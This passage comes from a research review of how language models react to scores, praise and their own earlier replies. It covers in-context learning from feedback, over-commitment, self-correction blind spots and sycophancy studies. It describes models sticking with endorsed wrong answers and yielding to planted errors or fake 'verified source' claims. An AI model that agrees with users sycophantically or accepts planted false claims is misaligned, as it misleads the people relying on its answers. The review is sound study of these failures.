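True scores raised repetition of the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or two thirds. A low starting rate can make a substantial effect look negligible. In the terms of the reward formula, the scores multiplied the odds of repetition by about 1.7. The same multiplier would raise a repetition rate of 70% to 80%, though nobody has shown that it applies to answers the model would already repeat that often.

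The rates also suggest that, for the worst attempt but not the best, showing it to the model matters far more than scoring it. The worst attempt became more than four times as common once the model had seen it. Showing the best attempt raised its rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding scores raised it further by a similar factor.

However, the rise from 1.8% to 3.0% may partly be noise. Kwon and colleagues report no margins of error for these rates, and their appendix gives 14.9% instead of 13.2% for the best attempt in last place and 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best attempt with a flipped score. These differences are about as large as the effect of the scores.

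The effect of placing the best attempt last is too large to dismiss in this way, but its cause is unclear. Moving the worst attempt to the end barely changed how often the model repeated it. Position may therefore strengthen the effect of a high score, or the model may be more likely to copy a good program when it comes last, whatever its score. The experiment did not test the best attempt in last place without scores, which would separate these explanations.

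Another result in the appendix suggests that scores may matter more when a model thinks about them first. When the model wrote a short comment on the record before answering, it repeated the best attempt in 5.7% of samples and the worst in 1.3%. Without the comment, the rates were 3.0% and 2.5%. Thinking might also have helped the model judge the programs for itself, and again there was no version without scores to compare with.

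### Whether the two papers conflict

Song and colleagues agree with Kwon and colleagues that models improve when they see a record of scored attempts, and that the scores have some influence. They disagree mostly because they measured different things. Song and colleagues compared the whole loop with other ways of using 50 attempts, and a model could do better with the loop even if it used only the attempts and ignored the scores. Kwon and colleagues kept the attempts the same and varied the scores, which isolates the effect of the scores but shows less about how useful the loop is.

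The tasks also differ. In the Game of 24, a score for each step shows where a solution went wrong, while a programming score gives only the share of tests that the whole program passed. A language model can, to some extent, find bugs in a program without a score, but in the abstract-writing task the score was its only information about the hidden text.

Results on ScienceWorld conflict. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini did worse when all the scores were zero. Kwon and colleagues found no clear difference between true and random scores with Qwen-3.5-9B, and a test with Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. The results might differ because the studies used different models, or because one used zeros and the other used random scores. Instructions are a less likely explanation, because both teams told the model to aim for high scores in that game.

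Feedback was essential for a task in earlier work by Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024). In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, they asked models to sort short messages into categories, such as bank customers' questions into 77 types. After each guess, they told the model in a sentence whether it was right. They then tested the model on messages it had not seen. In one version of the method, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the banking questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When they removed or inverted the feedback, the models hardly improved.

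The results plausibly differ from those of the programming experiments because the tasks differ. A model retrying the same programming problem can revise an earlier attempt, even a flawed one. To sort a new message, though, it needs feedback on which earlier messages it sorted correctly, because it would learn a wrong rule from wrong labels.

In the sorting task, the successful methods used feedback largely as a filter, keeping correct guesses in the context and discarding wrong ones. When Monea and colleagues used the simplest method, which kept every guess and truthfully marked it right or wrong, the models learned very little. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that a record of the highest-scoring attempts worked better than a record of the lowest-scoring ones. An ordinary chat has no such filter, so answers the user disliked usually stay in the transcript.

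### Learning from success and failure

The finding that models learn more from success than from failure has a precedent. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early Claude model, version 1.3, choose between pairs of slot machines 96 times. Each machine paid either 50 cents or nothing, and the prompt listed the results so far. The researchers then fitted a standard model of learning from psychology to the choices:

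$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(r_t - V_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the payout the player expects from a machine, $r_t is what the machine paid, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the expectation moves towards the result. The learning rate can take one value when the result is better than expected and another when it is worse. The best fit was 0.87 for better results and 0.10 for worse ones. With those rates, a player who expects 25 cents and receives 50 will expect about 47 cents next time, while a player who expects 25 cents and receives nothing will still expect 22.5 cents.

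The asymmetry depended on who had made the choice. When the prompt also gave the result of the machine Claude had not chosen, Claude learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. For both machines, it gave more weight to results that supported its choice. When the prompt said that someone else had played, the asymmetry disappeared. Small networks the researchers trained specifically for such games developed the same pattern, so it may be a sensible strategy for them.

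This resembles over-commitment, since a model that discounts the bad results of its own choices will stick to those choices for too long. But Schubert and colleagues inferred the learning rates from behaviour, and they acknowledge that another process could produce the pattern. A simple tendency to repeat earlier choices would also make a model appear to ignore its losses.

Later experiments make that explanation more plausible. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that were using software tools. Each model saw a command that it should not repeat, followed by a message that the command had failed. Among four possible commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The command's presence in the context accounted for 83% of the effect.

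In the comparison most relevant to praise, Gumaan followed the same command with a report of success, a report of failure or a neutral acknowledgement. With the neutral message, the log-probability of repeating the command rose by 9 to 22 units, depending on the model. A report of success added a further 1 to 3 units in all six models, but a report of failure added 2 to 4, which was more than success added in most models. Both increases are likely due to the reports mentioning details of the command again, which the neutral message does not do, rather than to success acting as a reward.

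Failure messages did reduce repetition slightly in a second task, where the models repaired programs and saw real error messages. The models could therefore make some use of negative feedback, but the text of the failed program influenced them much more.

Conversations may not show the same asymmetry. In Huang and Cai's experiment on moral verdicts, a user's opposition changed the base model's answers more than support did, whereas the slot-machine results would suggest the reverse. Unlike a loss on a slot machine, a user's objection gives the model an alternative and someone to agree with.

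### Feedback in words

Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical scores in ScienceWorld with four verbal labels, from "failure" to "success", which rated attempts without complimenting the model. The model did worse with flipped labels than with true ones, which had not happened with flipped numbers, so the words seem to have influenced it more. The labels made no such difference on the programming problems, where the model repeated the best attempt in 2.1% of samples and the worst in 2.9%.

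Most research on verbal feedback concerns corrections, which contain far more information than a label. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates methods that leave the model unchanged from methods that use feedback to train it. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues studied both in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026). They gave one model a hard problem and had a second model act as its teacher. The teacher could see the correct solution and explained what was wrong with each failed attempt without revealing the answer.

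Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved more problems over several rounds of this feedback, but many remained unsolved. In one example, the teacher told Gemini 2.5 Flash exactly which assumption had caused its error. The model defended its answer and repeated it. After a second correction, it gave the same answer again without any visible reasoning.

The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematical conversations of this kind, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. It also became better at using feedback on other subjects. On a set of linguistic puzzles, its success rate with a teacher rose from 42% to 56%, while ordinary training on single answers had no effect. How strongly a model responds to feedback in a conversation therefore depends on its training, and models with the same general ability may respond very differently to praise.

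Klissarov and colleagues ask whether such training could also encourage sycophancy. Their design gives some reason for concern, because the teacher always knew the answer and the model never had to decide whether to trust the feedback. The teacher also intervened only after mistakes, so the model never practised responding to approval. It is not known whether the model would give more weight to a user's mistaken approval after training than before.

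### From scores to praise

Scores in these experiments are informative partly because the model can compare them. Given scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it can identify which attempt to build on. When the café owner writes "Great answer" after a single explanation, the model has no other feedback to compare that praise with. The closest match is the success message in the tool experiment, which had no clear advantage over a failure message.

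Users tend to praise the latest answer, and Kwon and colleagues found by far the most repetition of good attempts in that position. Comparing praise with a neutral reply to the same answer, such as "OK, I have read that", removes the effect of position, unless praise and position strengthen each other.

The nearest equivalent to praising a wrong answer is giving the worst program a false top score. The model wrote that program again in 3.0% of samples, compared with 2.5% when the score was true. If praise worked the same way, mistakenly praising a bad answer would make the model slightly more likely to repeat it, but most of the repetition would be due to the answer itself.

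Feedback may affect opinions and explanations differently from code. A model can partly check a program by reading it, which limits how much a score can add, but it cannot check from the conversation whether the new café took the customers, so it may rely more on the owner's reaction. The abstract-writing result is consistent with this, because the score had a large effect where the model had little other information. The prompts in these experiments also labeled the numbers as scores and often asked the model to improve on them. A compliment in a chat comes with no such instruction, and the next message is often about something else.

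The effect of model size is also uncertain. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and small commercial models, none known to exceed 100 billion. Other work suggests that feedback could matter more in larger models. Monea and colleagues found that learning from feedback improved with size up to 72 billion parameters, and Gumaan found that larger models within a family copied failed commands less. Neither experiment tested the largest current models or used compliments.

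## How far models repeat themselves without praise

The café owner's chatbot may keep blaming the new café even if the owner never praises that explanation, because its earlier reply stays in the context. Suppose the chatbot blames the new café in 70% of fresh conversations, but in 95% of conversations where it has already done so once without praise. The earlier reply then adds 25 percentage points, and praise can add at most 5 more.

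### Isolating the effect of an earlier reply

To measure the pull, a researcher can keep the user's messages and change only the model's reply. Let $u_1$ be the owner's first message, $a_1$ the model's reply and $u_2$ the next question. The test compares

$$p(y \mid u_1, a_1, u_2; \theta) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y \mid u_1, n, u_2; \theta)$$

where $n$ is a neutral placeholder such as "Received". A researcher can also delete $a_1$, or ask $u_2$ in a fresh conversation. But a fresh conversation removes the owner's earlier messages too, so the answer might change just because the model no longer knows about the March sales. Placeholders avoid this problem, although they make for an odd conversation. When Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced earlier replies with random text, GPT-5.2 once apologised for having written "unrelated garbage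 text".

Even one word in an earlier reply can shift a model's later answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's previous reply in an opinion survey, then measured how the odds of each answer to a different question changed. The word shifted the second answer, although the conversation contained no request for consistency. The effect depended on the model's size and training, so a baseline from one model may not hold for another.

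### Consistency and over-commitment

Repeating an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. If someone asks the same question twice and adds no new information, a sensible adviser gives the same answer both times. An earlier reply may also contain work worth reusing, such as a long calculation.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, propose a standard for judging this:

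$$\pi(y \mid h) \approx \pi(y \mid c)$$

Here $h$ is a conversation in which the user reveals the facts over several messages, and $c$ is a single prompt containing all the same facts. The model should give each answer with the same probability in both cases. If its earlier replies shift its final answer away from the one it would give to $c$, it has over-committed. Meeting this standard doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the model may also be wrong when it gets all the facts at once.

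Suppose the owner mentions late in the conversation that sales began to fall two weeks before the new café opened. The chatbot should then be no more confident in X than if the owner had said so at the start.

*DERELAB* (2026) tested models on logic problems in which new information changes the correct answer. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of conversations about default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, but in only 5% of those about inheritance, where members of a category take on its properties. GPT-5 mini almost never kept an outdated answer, while the small open model Gemma 4 E4B did so in 64% of the inheritance conversations. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model misunderstood the new information, not because its first answer influenced it.

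### Early answers to incomplete questions

Lin and colleagues measured how strongly a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. They split 103 school mathematics problems into pieces and revealed one piece per message. The open model Qwen3 8B replied after every piece, often with a guess. It solved 87.4% of the problems when it received all the pieces in one message, but only 65.9% when it received them one at a time, even though it had the same facts by the last message.

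The researchers then took the finished conversations and replaced each earlier reply with an equally long string of acknowledgements, such as "Received" and "Noted". Accuracy rose to 80.6%. The model's own replies therefore explain about two thirds of the gap between 65.9% and 87.4%.

Results from 537 cases suggest that the model's earlier guesses made it less likely to give the right answer. In 324 cases, the model gave its earlier wrong answer at least as much probability as the right one. Hiding the guesses shifted the model substantially towards the right answer in these cases but made almost no difference in the other 213.

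A wrong answer can also mislead a model that has had the whole problem from the start. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B complete problems, each followed by a planted reply in which it seemed to have already reached a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. The test was severe because the planted reply described its calculation as checked, and the user then asked only for the final answer, which the model could have taken as a request to repeat it. The researchers had also turned off the model's thinking mode, so it had less opportunity to notice the error.

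### Carry-over in real chats

Real conversations contain fewer situations that lead a model to repeat its errors. Huang and colleagues took 350 chats from two public collections and had four models answer the later messages with different versions of the conversation history. They also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for errors carried over from earlier replies, and it found them in 104 (14%).

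In 39 cases, the most common type, the model stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply despite a new instruction. In another 27, it repeated a false claim. In one chat, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the old code that was wrong for the new method.

The researchers regenerated 96 of the faulty replies after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and Claude found no carried-over errors in the new replies. That rules out the length of the conversation as the main cause. But the result was partly inevitable, because a model cannot repeat a false fact from a reply that has been removed. Some errors might also have disappeared by chance if the replies had been regenerated with the original history.

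The 14% figure is not the chance that a model will repeat a doubtful claim such as X, because many of the chats contained no false claim to repeat and the count leaves out harmless repetition. The earlier replies also came from older GPT-4 models rather than GPT-5.2, so a model can evidently be misled by replies it did not write, as long as they appear in the conversation as its own.

### Carry-over of habits

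A model may also carry over a type of behaviour from one question to the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied wrong answers, refusals and sycophancy in simulated conversations, with 100 conversations for each model and dataset. They recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour (+) or not (−), and calculated how often one state followed the other. Their measure of carry-over, minus one, equals

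$$P(+ \mid +) - P(+ \mid -)$$

Repetition here means how much more likely a behaviour is after a reply that showed it than after one that did not. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, three open models gave a wrong answer 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, a difference of 12 percentage points.

However, the researchers had arranged the questions so that similar ones came together. Two neighbouring questions may both be hard, in which case the model will get both wrong even if its first answer has no influence on the second. To deal with this, they ran another test with Llama 3.1 8B, in which they compared replies to the same question after different histories. Their figures imply the following differences, in percentage points:

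| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row (three models) | Same question, different history (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 13 | 3 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 12 | 3 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a right answer | 33 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 14 | 13 |

The columns cover different models, so the comparison is rough, but most of the apparent carry-over of wrong answers and refusals probably comes from the similarity of the questions. Simhi and colleagues found that carry-over shrank when they shuffled the topics, and they concluded that it depends on a coherent conversation. Shuffling would also shrink it if similar questions had caused much of the carry-over.

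The carry-over of sycophancy is more robust in Llama but may be weaker in larger models. With similar questions in a row, the difference was 5 points for GPT-5 and −1 for Claude Opus 4.5 when the user suggested wrong answers, and 23 and 40 points, respectively, when the user suggested right ones.

A control conversation without praise should include any earlier agreement found in the praised conversation, because a model that has agreed with the user several times may keep agreeing without praise.

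### Confidence without praise

There is much less evidence that models become more confident just by continuing a conversation. Harshavardhan registered five predictions before running the five-turn elaboration experiment. The main prediction, that confidence would rise as the model elaborated, failed. Confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by less than one point in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prediction that all three models would drift the same way also failed.

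Open-ended questions showed more drift than factual ones, which was the one prediction that held. On open-ended questions, confidence fell by 9.4 points in Claude and rose by 2.6 in GPT-5.2 and 0.4 in Gemini, while on factual questions it did not change. These averages come from only five questions of each kind per model. In one follow-up prompt, the model also had to say what it was most and least confident about, which may have encouraged doubt.

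The results on calibration are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's calibration error rose from 0.36 on the first turn to 0.63 on the fifth, but it was only 0.06 on the fourth. In the fresh conversations used for comparison, Gemini's error fell from 0.33 on the first attempt to 0.01 on the second. Fresh conversations share no memory, so Gemini could not have learned between attempts, and the fall must come from chance or from how the study measured the error. The comparison is therefore too unreliable to support Harshavardhan's claim that a continuing conversation prevents a natural improvement.

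The best available baseline for measuring how praise affects a model's confidence is little or no change on factual questions and a small increase or decrease on open ones.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A model that repeats an error may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The measure is the self-correction blind spot:

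$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. If it falls from 80% to 20%, the blind spot is 75%. Across about 2,000 items, from trivial sums to long solutions, the blind spot averaged 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of thought, had little or no blind spot.

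Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary training examples are polished answers that rarely include words such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models are full of them. After Llama 3.1 8B trained on 5,306 examples from reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors. When Tsui moved models' own errors to the user's message, the models corrected 4.3–10.8% of them. That is a minimum for how many they could have corrected, as they may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest. The test also differs from an ordinary chat, because a model with an error in its own reply had to continue that reply, whereas the café owner's chatbot starts a new reply after the owner has written back.

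Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning and then asked the model to audit its work. In some versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, each with 30 tasks that the model had previously failed to correct. In ten combinations, repeating the claim in the most effective of these forms made the model 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to say that it was wrong. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points in the one combination where they tried it.

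The models' final answers did not improve significantly, because the models had often recalculated correctly without mentioning the error. A chatbot advising a business owner on prices might likewise drop an assumption without telling the owner it was a guess. A test of self-correction should therefore record both the advice and whether the chatbot admits it had guessed.

These results make the effect of endorsement harder to predict. "I agree, it is the new café" puts X in a user message, where the models in this experiment rejected claims more readily, at least when asked to look for errors. But the owner's agreement also suggests that X needs no checking. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5 72B in one test to treat a stored memory as true and not verify it, its acceptance of false claims rose from 3.3% to 70%. An endorsement is much weaker than that instruction, but it could also make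 a model more likely to accept a false claim.

### Remedies and their costs

Lin and colleagues compared several remedies on mathematics problems revealed piece by piece. They included the last row of this table only for comparison, but it shows what a user could gain by starting again with all the facts.

| What changes | Accuracy of Qwen3 8B | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.9% | None |
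| The model checks before each reply whether it has all the facts | 67.0% | Longer replies |
| The model restates the goal before each reply | 72.8% | Longer replies |
| A helper model of the same size rewrites the conversation as one request | 79.6% | An extra model call |
| Neutral placeholders replace earlier replies | 80.6% | Loss of useful earlier work |
| Extra training | 82.5% | Access to the weights and about 6,000 training conversations |
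| The user puts all the pieces in one new message | 87.4% | The user has to restate everything |

The training taught the model to answer a problem given in pieces over a conversation as it would if it had read the whole problem at once. It did not reduce accuracy on complete problems, and it raised accuracy after a planted wrong answer from 33.0% to 89.3%. The trained model could still use its earlier replies when it needed them. When the researchers had it choose a random number during the conversation and add that number to the final answer, its accuracy was unchanged.

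Removing replies lowers answer quality more in real chats, because users refer back to them. Huang and colleagues found that 36% of later messages made sense on their own. Replacing replies with placeholders reduced answer quality modestly, and deleting the whole history reduced it substantially. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies worked best, matching or beating the full history on quality for three of the four models with far less text to process. However, a summary might not help the café owner, because "The assistant blamed the new café" keeps the doubtful claim and drops any caveats that came with it.

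Prompting the model to doubt itself has mixed results. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89%. This requires writing into the model's reply, which most commercial services do not allow. Every item in the benchmark also contained an error, so Tsui could not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. General warnings did little in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Qwen2.5 72B identified the false claim in 17% of tasks when asked only to audit its reasoning, and in between 0% and 23% when given one of three warnings that its work might contain mistakes. Repeating the claim as a stored memory raised the rate to 70%, but someone first has to know which claim to repeat.

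The owner can avoid most of these problems by opening a new chat, listing the facts about March and asking for possible causes. The list should leave out the chatbot's earlier explanation, since mentioning it would put X back into the context.

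## Experiments in which the earlier answer is endorsed

In most experiments, endorsing a model's earlier answer changes its later answers only slightly, because the model would usually have kept the answer anyway. The effect can be larger when the model would sometimes have corrected a mistake. In one test, two models almost stopped correcting wrong answers after a user agreed with those answers. That test used only one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers did not intend the endorsement.

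### Advice that agrees with the model

*Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs* (Kumaran et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the effect of agreement. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described another language model, the adviser, and stated how often it was right (from 50% to 100%). The adviser's answer agreed with the model's, disagreed with it or was blank. The model could then change its answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of answer visibility, adviser accuracy and advice.

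The researchers made up the adviser, its answers and its accuracy. The prompt presented the adviser's agreement as coming from an expert with a known record, and contained no praise.

On average, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden, but these rates varied greatly with the kind of advice. After disagreement, it changed a visible answer in 39.2% of cases and a hidden one in 85.0%. After agreement, it never changed a visible answer and almost never changed a hidden one. It never changed a visible answer after blank advice either, so when the answer was visible, agreement could only affect Gemma's confidence.

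Seeing its own answer made Gemma about 21 percentage points more confident in it, averaged across the kinds of advice. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that agreeing advice added 17 points when the answer was hidden and 1 point when it was visible. The 1-point estimate is hard to interpret because confidence was already mostly above 90% when the answer was visible and could not rise much further.

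To test whether this confidence was excessive, they compared it with that of a Bayesian reasoner who started from the model's initial confidence and took the adviser's stated accuracy at face value. The table shows the average gap in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident in its first answer.

| Second prompt | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden, blank advice | 0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
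| Answer visible, blank advice | 21.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Answer hidden, advice agrees | 5.1 | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| Answer visible, advice agrees | 9.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Answer hidden, advice disagrees | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Answer visible, advice disagrees | 8.6 | 0.7 | −25.0 |

With the answer visible, all three models were less overconfident after agreement than after blank advice. This was because the agreement justified more of their existing confidence, not because they had become less sure. Similarly, an endorsement from a café owner who knows the business could make a chatbot's high confidence in X more reasonable, provided the owner has independent grounds, as the fictitious adviser supposedly did.

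### Why a visible answer is hard to give up

Kumaran and colleagues call the effect of seeing the earlier answer a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. They tested three possible explanations.

The model might simply copy the earlier answer regardless of the question. To check this, researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, but its own answer in only 8.8%. So its later answer still depended on the question, at least when the error was obvious.

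The bias might also arise because models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were also in the context. The bias was about as strong as before: models changed their answer in 17.2% of cases when it was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

The bias depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt said that the first answer came from another language model, Gemma changed it in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The models were less overconfident when the prompt asking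 for their confidence presented their answer as the user's.

The wording of an endorsement may therefore matter. "Your explanation is convincing" presents X as the chatbot's own answer, while "I think it is the new café" presents it as the owner's, so the first could strengthen the choice-supportive bias more.

### Advisers, sources and users

Models may also respond differently to an adviser with a stated accuracy than to a user. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and attributed the same wrong answer to different people and sources. A note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" made seven of the models abandon 45–88% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. A user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer had less influence on most of the models.

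They also found signs that models process endorsement by a source differently from endorsement by a user. In Qwen3.5 27B, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with each. Removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. Two other open models showed the same kind of separation.

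These endorsements introduced a wrong answer, whereas praise approves an answer the model has already given. The results are still a reason for caution about Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, because an adviser with a stated accuracy of 90% is more like a verified source than a café owner. If the owner cited a consultant's report that also blamed the new café, the chatbot might respond more strongly than it would to the owner's opinion.

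### When a user says "Yes, that's correct"

Tran (2026) tested endorsement by a user more directly in *Not One Belief*. After a model answered a short factual question, the user wrote "Yes, that's correct" and asked for the answer again. In other versions, the user asked again without endorsing the answer, called it wrong, or gave the right one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 trivia questions. The model first got 119 right and 81 wrong.

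| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 |
| Asks again and says to keep the answer unless sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 |
| "Yes, that's correct", then asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Repeats the model's answer and calls it correct | 0 | 2 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |

A simple endorsement had about the same effect as asking again. A stronger endorsement that repeated the answer may have made the model a little less likely to change it, with 2 changes in either direction compared with 16 after "Again, briefly." But repeating the answer could have this effect even without any approval.

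The test could not have detected much loss of self-correction, because asking again fixed at most 4 of the 81 errors. The latitude experiment had the same limitation when the first answer was visible. Both experiments are better evidence that endorsement doesn't help a model find its mistakes than that it does no harm.

Tran also measured confidence in several ways, with conflicting results. After the simple endorsement, Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell by 10 percentage points, while the probability it assigned to the words of its answer rose. Its own estimate of whether the answer was true barely changed. Each measure changed by almost exactly as much when the user asked again without endorsing anything, so the endorsement itself seems to have had no effect. The stated confidence of the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 rose slightly after the endorsement, by 1.3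 and 4.4 points.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such conflicts. Stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow the evidence and correctness more closely. If the café chatbot's stated confidence in X rises from 70% to 90% after an endorsement, it may have become readier to stand by X without finding X more probable.

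### When discouraging revision helps

False endorsements can improve accuracy. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions. At three stages of training, they gave each of its answers back to it with a comment that did not depend on whether the answer was right, and measured accuracy.

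The model's accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points higher after a comment that its answer was correct than after a neutral request to review its work, and 3.7 to 9.2 points lower after a comment that its answer was incorrect. Most of the endorsements were false, because the model's first answers were correct only 29–42% of the time.

The neutral review had lowered accuracy by about 0.5 to 0.7 points, so the gain after endorsement did little more than return it to the level of the first answers. This model was poor at revising its work. When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. An endorsement that discourages such a model from revising prevents more errors than it leaves uncorrected.

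The comment that endorsed the answer also told the model to verify it and return it, and those instructions may have produced some of the stability. But the result shows why the effect of endorsement on accuracy can't be inferred from its effect on stability. If a model is good at finding its own mistakes, the same stability will make it less accurate.

### Replaying a conversation with and without one line

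Huang and Zhang (2026) tested endorsement in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. Their method, SycoLens, replays a conversation with a question, a committed answer and one more message from the user. That message contains a single line being tested, followed by a fixed request for a final answer. The control is identical except that it omits the tested line. They ran about 760,000 replays with eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

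One of the nine lines, called the support line, endorses the committed answer. When the question is whether an action was wrong or acceptable, the user says "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was" and names the model's own verdict. Another line uses the same words with the opposite verdict, so support and opposition differ in one word and are easier to compare than in most experiments. The support line is still more than a compliment, because the user states a verdict and claims to have thought about it.

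The first questions were 240 short moral stories. Each model judged every story 21 times and nearly always gave the same verdict on most of them, so support could do little to make that verdict more frequent. The more informative cases are those in which a model occasionally gave the opposite verdict and the researchers used that unusual verdict as the committed answer.

Even without support, an unusual answer in the conversation considerably influenced the models' later verdicts. If they had ignored it and judged these stories afresh, they would have returned to their usual verdict about 79% of the time. When they could see their own unusual answer, they did so about 33% of the time. The rate was about 42% when the researchers planted only the unusual verdict and about 31% when they planted a rationale with it. These figures pool nine models, which differed a good deal.

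The support line made eight of ten models even less likely to return to their usual verdict. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned about 39% of their unusual verdicts even after the user had endorsed them. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested separately, almost never changed its verdict after the control, the support line or an opposing opinion, so there were almost no changes for the support line to prevent.

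This is fairly direct evidence that a user's endorsement can make a model more committed to its answer. The user supplied no facts about the story, yet the model kept a verdict it would usually have rejected. It is harder to judge whether the model was over-committed, because moral stories have no agreed answer and a user's considered opinion might deserve some weight.

### Endorsed errors that models stopped correcting

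The second set of questions had right answers. A simple program repeatedly updated two counters, and the model had to say whether one of them would end up above or below a given number. In one part of the study, Huang and Zhang planted a wrong final value and a wrong verdict in the replies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, then asked the models for a final answer.

Without any comment from the user, Sonnet corrected the planted answer in 11% of replays and Haiku in 41%. When the user endorsed it, those rates fell by 11.3 and 40.3 percentage points, to almost zero.

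Huang and Zhang tested this by accident. The user's line was supposed to oppose the planted answer, but a wording error made it agree. They noticed the mistake and reported the results according to what the line actually said. The comparison is still valid because the control differed only in lacking that line. But because of the error, the study has no control that mentions the planted verdict without approving of it, so repeating the verdict might have caused some of the lost corrections.

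The results also may not generalise far because both models come from one company, every endorsement used the same wording, and the wrong answers were planted. Planted errors may be easier to correct than natural ones, which come from the model's own bad reasoning. But Tsui found that models often miss planted errors in their own replies, so the low correction rates without endorsement are not unique to this test.

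The form of the wrong answer also mattered. When the planted reply contained a full calculation with one error, Sonnet corrected the answer in only 0.3% of replays even without any endorsement, so the user's agreement could hardly lower the rate further. A chatbot that has written a long argument for X may be similarly unlikely to correct itself, even before the café owner responds.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* gives another example of a model's own reasoning blocking correction. The test used multiple-choice questions that models were unsure about. A short note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of wrong answers when the earlier reply was absent, but only 23.3% when the model could see its own reasoning. Adding a true explanation to the note raised the 23.3% to 71.4%. Nobody had endorsed the wrong answers, so if a model corrects fewer answers after praise, the drop shouldn't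 be attributed to the praise unless the control conversation contains the same reasoning.

### Comparing support with criticism

Huang and Zhang's figures for Sonnet allow a direct comparison on 19 arithmetic problems with the same planted wrong values. The researchers do not state the rates after criticism, but those rates can be calculated from the differences they report.

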